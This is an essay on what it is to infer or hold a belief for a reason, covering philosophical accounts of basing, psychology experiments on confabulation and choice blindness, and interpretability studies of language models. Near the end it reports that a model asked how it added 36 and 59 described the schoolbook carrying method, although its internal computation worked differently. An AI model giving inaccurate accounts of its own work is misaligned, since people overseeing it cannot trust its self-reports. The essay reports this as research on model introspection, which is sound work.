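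In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter try to simplify the story without losing its point. In their version, a lawyer works for a group of brain scientists who have made all evidence about her client's guilt or innocence causally inert in her. She reasons carefully through good evidence that he is innocent, recognises that it is good, and would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter think she has plainly inferred that he is innocent, and that her belief is probably justified too. They do not claim that Lehrer's lawyer *knows* his client is innocent, because he could too easily have ended up with a false belief. This gives up the first step of Lehrer's argument, so their case depends on whether the lawyers really make an inference.

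### Basing as a matter of belief

Bondy and Carter defend a belief-based account of basing, on which a person holds a belief for a reason because she believes that the reason supports it. Kieran Setiya has defended a very simple version, on which to believe something for a reason is to believe it and to believe that the reason is evidence for it. Jewell objects that this leaves out any explanatory connection between the two beliefs.

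Ram Neta's story of Roderick shows why the connection matters. Roderick is a dying philosopher who thinks his life was worthless except that he solved the Gettier problem, a puzzle about how to define knowledge. A visitor proves to him that his solution fails. Roderick believes this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless, but he comes to believe that conclusion from despair alone.

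Bondy and Carter reply that Roderick thinks the failure of his solution supports the conclusion that his life is worthless, but he does not think that his *belief* that the solution failed supports his *belief* that his life is worthless. If he did, they say, he would have made the inference. This is hard to accept, because Roderick could have that further thought about his beliefs and still be convinced only by despair. The same goes for the student who follows a proof but believes the theorem on her teacher's word. She may well think that her belief in the premises is a good reason for her belief in the theorem, though it isn't why she believes it.

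Bondy and Carter also consider the objection that a basis should explain why someone holds a belief. They reply that the explanation need not be causal. But they would then have to say what a non-causal explanation of the lawyer's belief would explain, since he would believe the same thing without the evidence.

### Giving a reason as taking a stand

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, starts from what people do when they give reasons. He opposes what he calls the Spectatorial Conception, the view that a person's reasons are already fixed before she tries to state them, so she can only discover and report them. He argues against Gilbert Harman, among others, who held that people reach their beliefs largely through unconscious reasoning and that their reasons are the considerations used in that reasoning.

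Leite points out that people seldom look for their reasons by examining their own psychology. Suppose a juror believes that the suspect is innocent, and someone asks her why. She thinks about the suspect and the evidence. If she cites an alibi, another juror might ask whether she is really willing to base her belief on the word of a convicted felon. That question would be odd if she had only been describing how her mind works. And if she answered that, to the best of her knowledge, the alibi was her reason, people would tell her to make up her mind, not to investigate further.

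Harman could accept that people talk like this and still think they are mistaken, so Leite argues that the Spectatorial Conception cannot explain why we hold people to the reasons they give. If the juror were only offering a hypothesis about herself, she could be unconcerned when someone discredited the alibi, because her belief might really rest on something better. She could even say something Leite finds incoherent: "My belief is based on the alibi, but I don't base it on the alibi, because the alibi is worthless."

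The second argument is less persuasive than the first. A woman might say that she still believes she is bad at arithmetic because of a remark her uncle made when she was eight, though she knows the remark was worthless. Leite would rightly call this irrational, but her statement makes sense.

Leite proposes that a person believes something for a reason when two conditions hold. First, she accepts the reason, endorses it as adequate, and is committed to responding suitably if it proves inadequate, for example by giving up the belief or looking for better support. Second, this endorsement and commitment help explain what she believes and does, in the way we ordinarily explain people's beliefs and actions. His proposal does not imply that a person's reasons are whatever she says they are.

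She can often meet the first condition by deciding on a reason or declaring it, but she can also meet it without saying anything. If someone crossing a snowy meadow sees footprints and remarks that somebody has been there recently, she takes on the commitment just by forming the belief in that way.

On this account, a hidden cause is not a reason unless the person can somehow acknowledge it. Leite imagines a man whose belief comes from good considerations but who can offer only bad ones in its defense, even though he is not tired, forgetful or upset. Leite says of the good considerations, "At most, those reasons affected him." He would presumably say much the same about Siegel's customer at the post office if nothing could bring her to acknowledge the clerk's tone of voice as a reason. But he does not require her to be articulate. A mechanic who cannot explain his diagnosis can still acknowledge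 his reason by tapping the fuel pump with a screwdriver and saying, "Listen to that."

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle have developed a similar idea into a theory of self-knowledge. In *Authority and Estrangement*, Moran begins with an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks a woman whether she believes that it will rain tomorrow, she considers the clouds and the forecast rather than searching her mind for the belief. She learns what she believes by deciding whether it will rain. Moran thinks she is entitled to do this because, as a rational person, she can take her belief to be the one her reasons lead her to. If she learned from a therapist that she believed her brother had betrayed her, but found no betrayal when she thought about him, she would know of this belief only as an observer would.

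The same method seems to work for reasons. To say why she believes it will rain, the woman considers what shows that it will. If she settles on the forecast, she knows it is her reason because she has just made it her reason, and she doesn't need to detect a causal link. Boyle adds that believing is itself an exercise of reason that continues as long as the person holds the belief, rather than a state that deliberation produces and leaves behind. He can therefore extend the view to beliefs she formed long ago, since in holding them she is still judging what supports them.

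This explains how people can usually say at once why they believe something, without observing themselves. The explanation works less well when a person has several good reasons. Turri's butcher looks outward and finds that the scale and his eye both support his belief about the weight of the meat. He can decide to rely on the scale from now on, but thinking about the meat won't tell him which one he relied on a moment ago, because the scale and his eye are just as good evidence whichever one he used.

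### How much is left to causation

Koziolek (2021), in *Inferring as a way of knowing*, gives the reasoner's opinion a smaller role. He holds that to infer is to come to believe something on the basis of something else one already believes, and that this can happen in two ways:

- some beliefs *rationally* cause another, which means that they cause it in a way that produces knowledge or could produce it;
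- some beliefs cause another deviantly, and the believer thereby comes to think, mistakenly, that they caused it rationally.

In Turri's example, Wilt's brain malfunctions so that his belief about wilted lettuce produces a belief about football. If the malfunction also convinced him that the lettuce had rationally led him to his conclusion, he would have made an inference by Koziolek's second clause, though a dreadful one. His false opinion would be part of what made it an inference. He would be right that he inferred the conclusion but wrong about how he reached it. Koziolek's first clause requires no such opinion. Lehrer's lawyer fits neither clause, because his belief in the evidence causes nothing.

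Jenkins (2018), in *How inference isn't "blind"*, argues that Koziolek's account is still too causal to explain how people are aware of their own inferences. On Jenkins's view, to infer is to accept a conclusion while manifesting awareness that one is inferring it, and this self-knowledge, rather than any cause, makes the act an inference. But awareness has to be awareness *of* something, and a person can be convinced that she is inferring when she is only rationalizing a prejudice. Jenkins needs some way to distinguish this mistaken conviction from real awareness of inferring without appealing to causes.

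Valaris, in *Reasoning and Regress*, likewise denies that a conclusion counts as reasoned just because it has the right causes. In his example, Mary knows that a snake is an asp viper and that if it is an asp viper, it is venomous, so she concludes that it is venomous. Valaris thinks she must also believe that her conclusion follows. On a purely causal view, this belief has no obvious role. If it helps to cause the conclusion, it seems to be an extra premise, and Carroll's regress begins. If it only enables the premises to cause the conclusion, we need to know why it is necessary, since beliefs often cause other beliefs without an enabling belief. Most philosophers who notice this problem conclude that reasoning does not require the belief, but Valaris concludes that reasoning isn't just a causal process and that the belief is part of what Mary's reasoning consists in.

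Valaris's claim covers only conscious, explicit reasoning, not every belief held for a reason. Even for explicit reasoning, he describes something a reasoner must believe, and the student who trusts her teacher believes it too.

Valaris also gives an example, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, of a reasoner whose account of his inference is true but does not show that he reasoned well. Tom sees certain spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die, because he believes that demons mark the dying with such spots. The spots happen to be a symptom of a fatal disease. Tom can correctly say that he inferred Bob's death from the spots, and they are evidence of it, but he is not justified in taking them as evidence. Valaris concludes that the state of taking something as support must itself be open to criticism, like a belief and unlike a mere seeming. A person's authority about what her reason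 is does not extend to whether it is a good one.

In *What the Tortoise Should Do*, Miracchi Titus and Carter describe a general dilemma about basing. If basing is a neutral process, it does not seem to be something a person does from her own point of view. If it requires beliefs that link reasons to conclusions, it becomes too intellectual and may lead to a regress. They try to avoid the dilemma by explaining basing in terms of knowledge.

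### When the stated reason did no work

Rationalisation is the hardest test for all these views. Suppose a father believes that his daughter's boyfriend is unreliable. Asked why, he sincerely replies that the young man has lost three jobs in a year, which is a fairly good reason. His daughter then explains that all three firms went bankrupt, and he agrees that the lost jobs show nothing. But he is still just as sure that the boyfriend is unreliable, and now mentions that the young man was late for dinner.

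The survival of the belief does not prove that it was never based on the jobs. The father might have had two reasons from the start, or he might have thought of the dinner as soon as he saw that he needed better support, which Leite's account permits. His undiminished confidence is more suspicious. If every reason he offers can fail without affecting his belief, something else is sustaining it, perhaps a dislike of the boyfriend that he has never admitted to himself.

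On a purely belief-based account, the father held his opinion because of the lost jobs for as long as he thought they supported it. That seems wrong, because the lost jobs made no difference to what he thought. Leite agrees. He says that a rationaliser may sincerely offer a reason, and even use it when he thinks the matter over alone, but it is not his reason if it does not explain why he believes as he does. By the same standard, the evidence is not the reason Lehrer's lawyer believes his client is innocent.

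This makes Leite's view more plausible but also limits how much it can help introspection. He thinks that declaring a reason makes it one's reason as long as one's rationality is unimpaired. But the father has no sense of any impairment. He looks outward, finds a consideration that supports his belief and commits himself to it, just as the juror does with the alibi. He cannot find out whether this commitment made the consideration his reason by making another commitment.

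By citing the lost jobs, he still commits himself to defending them as a reason for his conclusion. When they turn out not to support it, his daughter can fairly demand that he change his mind or find a better reason, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that the jobs may never have been his real reason.

### The reason then and the reason now

An avowal is a sincere first-person declaration, such as "I believe it because of the report". It can concern either the reason someone endorses now or the reason that moved her when she formed the belief. Suppose a neighbour tells a woman in June that a footbridge is unsafe, and she believes it. In September she reads the engineer's report and sees that it settles the matter. She then learns that the neighbour makes such things up. If asked why she thinks the bridge is unsafe, she can truthfully cite the report. She may come to feel that the report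 was her reason all along, but it cannot have convinced her in June, before she had read it.

Jewell argues that we can change the reasons for which we believe something, but not the belief's history. He uses this difference to argue against theories, such as Harman's, on which a person's reasons depend on the reasoning that led to the belief. Leite (2008), in *Believing one's reasons are good*, likewise says that someone who did not reach a belief by explicit reasoning can still give it a current reason, for instance by citing that reason in a sincere attempt to justify the belief.

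Sometimes there is no earlier reason to report. Leite gives the example of his belief that he lives in the United States. Countless experiences have produced and reinforced it, and it fits with nearly everything else he believes, but he doubts that he bases it on any of these in particular. If someone challenged him and he cited his address, he might be giving the belief a basis for the first time. He could do this sincerely, and his answer would sound just like a report of a reason he had held for years.

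An avowal can therefore settle what a person now counts as her reason and what she must answer for. If she is thinking rationally, it can also help settle what her belief now rests on. But an inference happens at a particular time, so what she avows now cannot settle what she inferred in June and is at best evidence of what moved her then.

The reason a person endorses is most likely to be the reason that moved her if she makes up her mind as she speaks. If the woman had not thought about the bridge before reading the report, and immediately concluded from it that the bridge was unsafe, the reason she endorsed would normally also be the one that moved her. By the following spring, she would have to rely on memory. To find out what first convinced her, she might do better to check the messages she sent at the time than to think again about what is wrong with the bridge.

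## What experiments show about people's access to their reasons

A woman who tries to remember what first convinced her that a footbridge was unsafe can check her memory only if she has a record. Psychologists can check people's explanations by changing one thing for some participants and not for others, seeing whether it affects their judgments, and then asking them why they judged as they did. Most of these experiments concern preferences, choices and moral verdicts, which people may reach without inferring them from anything. But the experiments test how well people know what led them to a judgment, and a person would have to know this to know that she had inferred a conclusion.

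### Stockings, cords and detergents

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

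Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually look along a row before they choose, which would favour whatever they see last. They also admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. An explanation can also leave out a cause and still give the right reason. Perhaps coming last made the right-hand pair look sheerer to some people, who then concluded from its sheerness that it was the best. If so, they reported their premise correctly without knowing what had made them believe it.

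Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord, and after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. Once they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

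Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Some said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. But Maier had first shown some people a different cue, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be no help. Every one of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. So even the people who gave the right answer may simply have picked the hint that seemed most likely.

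The clearest case of association comes from a study in which 81 male students memorised pairs of words. Nisbett and Wilson expected some of the pairs to influence later answers, so that learning "ocean" and "moon", for instance, would make students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About half of those who gave an expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been true. But the others readily gave reasons too, although their answers came from an association.

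### The comparison with outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their responses by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by observing what influenced them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

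This proposal implies that an outsider should be able to give much the same explanations. In one test, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. The researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies, but this made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact. Readers whose copies lacked it predicted that it would have almost the same effect.

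In a more detailed comparison, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and varied five factors. Four were in the file: whether it described her as attractive, praised her academic record, mentioned a serious car accident, or reported that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The fifth was whether the women expected to meet her. They judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each factor had influenced each judgment. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such factors would influence their own judgments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

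| Judgment | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated .98 with the actual effects, although the observers had no judgment of the applicant to introspect. They only needed to know that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. The figure of .94 is therefore not evidence of excellent introspection. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Researchers have since made the same kind of comparison with language models.

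On the other three judgments, the participants' errors closely resembled the observers'. This is the best evidence that both groups were relying on common opinion. Agreement alone would not prove that participants were guessing, since both groups could have worked out the same right answers independently, but shared mistakes are more suspicious.

This evidence is still about averages. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and each reader knows how it affected her own judgment. The average effect is then zero, and the average reported effect may be zero too, but neither average shows how well each reader knew her own mind. The experiment could not measure this, because nobody judged the same applicant both with and without the coffee. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and their reanalysis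 found evidence that participants had some access to their own processes.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises a further objection, that the similarity between participants and observers confounds the test. People's theories about what influences them may come partly from having noticed what influenced them before. An observer could then be drawing on her own past introspection, so introspection may have played a part even when she agrees with the participants. But this would not explain why both groups were so often wrong.

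Nisbett and Wilson write that they chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies therefore show that people can be badly wrong about what influenced their ordinary judgments without noticing it, but not how often this happens.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

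The experiment with the stockings cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong about her reasons, since some shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual errors. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, he then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

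The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of them, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including all the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards, the total was at most 26 per cent. Participants noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

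Some of the explanations people gave after a swap could not have been true. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted the original choice but not the new photograph, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to classify, such as that the woman had a nice face, because they could apply to either photograph.

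The researchers also compared these explanations with the ones people gave for choices they had actually made. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the two kinds. After a swap, people questioned their own motives more often, but still in only 5 per cent of their explanations. Of the participants who had noticed none of the swaps, 84 per cent said they would have noticed a swap if anyone had tried one.

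Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, on which confabulation is normal and truthful explanation needs proving. The experiment does not establish this. After a swap, a participant is holding misleading evidence about which face she chose. Without a swap, she may well remember what she liked. The similarity between explanations given with and without a swap supports a narrower conclusion, that neither confidence nor detail helps a listener tell a remembered reason from an invented one. They probably don't help the speaker either, or more participants would have hesitated.

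A defender of Leite might say that some participants were giving a reason on the spot, as people can when someone challenges a belief they have never thought about. A man who praises the earrings of the woman in the photograph may sincerely like them, and they may give him a reason to prefer her from now on. But if he says he *chose* her for her earrings, and the woman he chose wore none, he is wrong about why he made his choice.

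Choice blindness occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams by taste or two teas by smell, then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the alternatives were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

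### Principles people follow but cannot state

Choosing a face may involve no premises at all, so an inability to say why one chose it need not mean that any premises were hidden. Moral judgments are a better test, because people commonly defend them with principles. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied three:

- the action principle, that causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act;
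- the intention principle, that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect;
- the contact principle, that harming someone through physical contact is worse than causing equal harm without it.

Before asking whether people could state these principles, the researchers checked that people's judgments followed them. Visitors to a website read 32 short scenarios and rated what the main character did on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios were paired, and the two in each pair differed in one respect. In several pairs, a boxcar is heading for five people. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow the boxcar down. Evan drops a man off the footbridge for the same purpose, but does it by pulling a lever. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar down a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops a man in front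 of the boxcar. Comparing Frank with Evan tests the contact principle, and comparing Evan with Dennis tests the intention principle.

The average ratings from the 332 people analysed followed the relevant principle in all 18 pairs, though the difference in one pair was not statistically significant. The researchers then showed people some of the pairs they had judged differently and asked them to justify the difference. The table shows the share of 526 justifications that had each feature. A justification could have more than one.

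| Principle | Gave an adequate justification | Expressed uncertainty about how to justify it | Denied any moral difference | Claimed a slip or relied on facts not in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

To give an adequate justification, a person had only to mention a factual difference between the two stories that could account for her ratings, and to imply that she had relied on it. She did not have to state a general principle. In about two thirds of the justifications for the intention pairs, people failed to do even this. They did not say, for example, that Evan used the man's body to stop the boxcar while Dennis did not. So they could not cite the particular fact that would have served as a premise, let alone formulate a rule they had applied. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007)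 examined the same principle with a larger set of online responses in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*.

With the contact principle, people could often identify the difference but did not want to defend it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive." Cushman and colleagues suggest that physical contact influenced people's judgments without conscious reasoning, and that people worked out its influence only when they saw the stories side by side. They think it unlikely that people consciously reasoned from a principle and then disowned it a few minutes later.

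People could have worked out the action principle in the same way, so the 81 per cent figure does not show that they reasoned from it. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

Whether the judgments about intention were inferences depends on the theory of inference. If people could not become aware of relying on the difference between means and side effects, Boghossian would say the judgments were not inferences, and Siegel could say they were. The experiment does not quite show that people *could not* become aware of the difference, because someone who doesn't think of it while typing an answer might recognise it after talking with a philosopher for an hour.

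### When people report accurately

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known defence of verbal reports. In 1984 they wrote that it was time for such reports "to reassume their position as a rich source of data" (quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*). On their account, accuracy depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report the thoughts that occupy their attention, so the best method is to have them think aloud while they work. If the researcher waits, they forget some of these thoughts. If she asks them *why* they did something, they may have to construct an explanation from things they never attended to.

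Someone adding 27 and 38 aloud might say that 7 and 8 make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. It would be strange to think she was guessing how people usually add. But she hasn't explained how she knew that 7 and 8 make 15. Nisbett and Wilson would say that she has reported intermediate results, not the process that produced them. They describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same, but he could not say how he had remembered his uncle's name.

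Nisbett and Wilson therefore disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than their main claims suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a good deal about their sensations, plans and feelings and about what has their attention. In their experiments, they mostly asked people who had already made a judgment what had influenced it, and Ericsson and Simon also expect errors in such reports. The difference between thoughts and processes matters for inference because a person can have a premise in mind. Her thinking aloud may be good evidence that she thought of the rain before she thought of the wet streets, but it is weaker evidence that she drew the conclusion *from* the rain and not by association.

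People can also give some account of how heavily they weigh different considerations. Researchers have asked clinical psychologists to diagnose a series of patients from test scores, and stockbrokers to assess a series of shares. The researchers then estimated statistically how much each factor had affected the judgments, and compared these estimates with the weights the experts said they had used. According to Nisbett and Wilson, these studies found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found some agreement.

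Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training. A clinician knows which scores she is supposed to take seriously, and could have stated the weights before seeing any patients. They recommend asking each expert what weights a colleague would use, to see whether she describes herself any better. This is a sensible control, but an expert who did no better could still be right about her reasons. If she learned a rule and followed it, she can state her reason correctly from memory, without confabulating and perhaps without introspecting.

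More recently, Adam Morris, M. J. Crockett and colleagues compared people's reports of how they weighed the features of different options with weights estimated from their choices, and found that the reports were often fairly accurate. Accurate reports are easier to give here than in the stockings experiment because the features are in plain view and people expect them to matter. A shopper who compares flats by rent and distance from work is at least looking at the features that influence her choice, while nobody examining stockings is thinking about their order on the table.

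Help from an interviewer may also improve people's reports. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment, but for some choices an expert guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent in the original experiment. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can gain access to them through specific mental acts.

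This is a large improvement, and it suggests that some choice blindness comes from inattention. But detecting a swap shows only that a participant knows which face she chose, and she could still be wrong about why she preferred it. Careful questioning may also make people suspicious, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps if they had been looking for them. To show that guidance reveals reasons, an experimenter would have to influence the choice in a known way and test whether guided participants could identify the influence.

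### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers an explanation of why people's reports are so uneven. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (National Humanities Center, 2011), he argues that people learn what they think much as they learn what others think, by interpreting the evidence of their senses. A person has more evidence about herself, because she can hear her inner speech and see her mental images, but she still has to interpret it. Carruthers calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory.

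Carruthers's claim goes further than that of Nisbett and Wilson, who doubted that people observe their mental processes but granted them much better knowledge of their own plans and evaluations. He holds that a woman knows she has decided to go home only by interpreting something, such as the words "time to go" running through her head, and that she does this too quickly to notice.

The theory predicts that people will attribute a thought to themselves only when they have some sensory cue, which may be internal. It also predicts that misleading cues will lead them to make mistakes about themselves similar to those they make about others. The choice-blindness experiment fits these predictions well. Someone who sees another person holding a photograph which that person apparently chose will look at the face in it to explain the choice, and the participants did the same to explain their own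 apparent choices. Peters (2017) mentions further evidence that Carruthers uses, including experiments in which people's posture or head-nodding affected the attitudes they attributed to themselves.

Peters also explains how Carruthers answers the objection that self-knowledge does not feel like interpretation. The participants in these experiments were interpreting themselves, and it didn't feel like interpretation to them either, so the feeling of direct access is poor evidence of direct access. But this does not show that people *always* interpret themselves. Someone with direct access to some of her thoughts might turn to interpretation when that access failed, without noticing the change. To rule this out, Carruthers needs cases in which people make the mistakes his theory predicts even though direct access, if it existed, should have succeeded. People's errors about the effect of the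 stockings' position are not such cases, because even someone who believes in direct access need not expect it to reveal that effect.

Audi requires that a person be disposed to attribute her belief to her reason without inference. If Carruthers is right, any such attribution would involve interpretation, so nobody would meet this requirement unless Audi meant to exclude only inferences that the person notices. Carruthers's view is less of a problem for Boghossian's self-awareness condition, because a person can become aware of something by interpreting evidence. But she cannot claim that her awareness is immune to the errors an observer might make.

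In many cases, inner speech would still give a person better evidence about her own reasoning than an observer has. If a woman wakes and thinks the words "it rained, so the streets are wet," she has a good clue, which nobody else has, that she inferred the wet streets from the rain. But the father who disliked his daughter's boyfriend could have thought, just as clearly, "He has lost three jobs, so he is unreliable." Both would sincerely and accurately report what went through their minds. To find out which of them had drawn a conclusion from the stated premise, someone would have to take the premise away, as the daughter did, and see what happened to the belief.

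## Whether a trained network's internal steps count as inference

Researchers can remove or change a premise while a trained neural network is running, because they can read and alter every number it computes. They don't have to ask the network anything, so they can study whether its internal steps are inferences without first settling whether it can report them.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and another component processes each token's information separately. The last layer gives each possible next token a probability. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. What each layer does depends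 on its weights, numbers that training adjusted little by little until the model predicted text well. Nobody wrote an instruction about the capital of Texas or how to use such a fact.

If a model answers a question immediately, it computes the first word of the answer in a single pass through its layers. Any inference before that word must therefore take place in the lists of numbers its layers compute.

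### Changing a premise inside the network

Suppose that a network reaches a conclusion Q through an internal state that represents a premise P. A researcher can locate this state and replace it with one that represents a different premise, P′, without changing the text. If the network derived Q from P, it should now give Q′, the conclusion that P′ supports. This result would be stronger evidence of derivation than just any change of answer, because damage to almost any part of a network can change its answers but is unlikely to produce exactly the one that the new premise supports.

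Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, carried out this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person who had to work this out would first think of Texas. The researchers wanted to know whether the model also took this step or had only memorised the answer, and they proceeded as follows:

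1. Single neurons in a model tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that roughly reproduces the neurons' activity using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. They traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".
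3. They checked this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that prepare it to name a capital, it continued with words that were not capitals.
4. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

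Here P is that the state is Texas, and P′ is that it is California. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so changing the internal state must have changed the answer.

### What the test leaves open

The swap shows that the model's answer can depend on the content of an intermediate state, but not how much the answer "Austin" normally depends on that state. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct links from the Dallas features to the Austin features, as if the model had partly memorised the pair. The California features overrode this shortcut, but without the swap the shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin". The model is in a similar position to Turri's butcher, who had two good ways of reaching the same judgment about the meat.

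Association could also explain the result of the swap. Someone who had often heard "Texas" with "Austin" and "California" with "Sacramento" might go from each state to its capital by habit. Such a habit would not depend on what the question asked, but the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital. Still, training might have linked the combination of "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", and it is hard to say how this would differ from knowing the fact and using it. One test would be to tell the model that Texas had just moved its capital to Houston. If it immediately answered "Houston" to the question about Dallas, the old link could not fully explain its answer.

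The test works better on deviant causal chains, such as that of the man who perspired because his thoughts about heat and perspiring excited him. Suppose we replaced his thought that the room is hot with the thought that it is freezing, which supports the conclusion that he will shiver. If this excited him just as much, he would still perspire and still believe that he was perspiring. The test would reveal the deviance because his conclusion would not change to fit the new premise. A deviant chain might give the right result for one new premise by luck, but only a very strange one would do so for every premise we tried.

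The researchers choose how strongly to activate the new features, and they had to activate them more strongly in some other swaps, where the replacement was not an American state. They say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successes, so the Dallas example is good evidence that a model can work this way but not that it usually does.

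### A sum done by two routes

The same researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One was approximate, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

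When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method: it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but when the researchers traced the sum again in this conversation, they found the same features as before, with the rough estimate in place of the carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights. Its answer resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who explained their judgments with theories they shared with the people around them.

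The model's false explanation isn't evidence that it failed to infer the sum. If the total is near 92 and ends in 5, that is a good reason to conclude that it is 95, though it isn't the method usually taught in school. It also doesn't matter much that the model looked up the last digit, since most adults have memorised what 6 and 9 make and can still work out 36 plus 59.

The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 in text that contains no sums, so the entry is more than a memorised answer to one problem. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for endings in 6 and 9 with one for two endings in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The swap succeeded again, since 9 plus 9 is 18, which ends in 8.

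### When models combine facts and when they recall answers

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied how often models reach an answer through an intermediate step. They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the model must identify Stevie Wonder from the song and then identify his mother. They found strong evidence of both steps for some types of prompt, but only moderate evidence of the second step on average.

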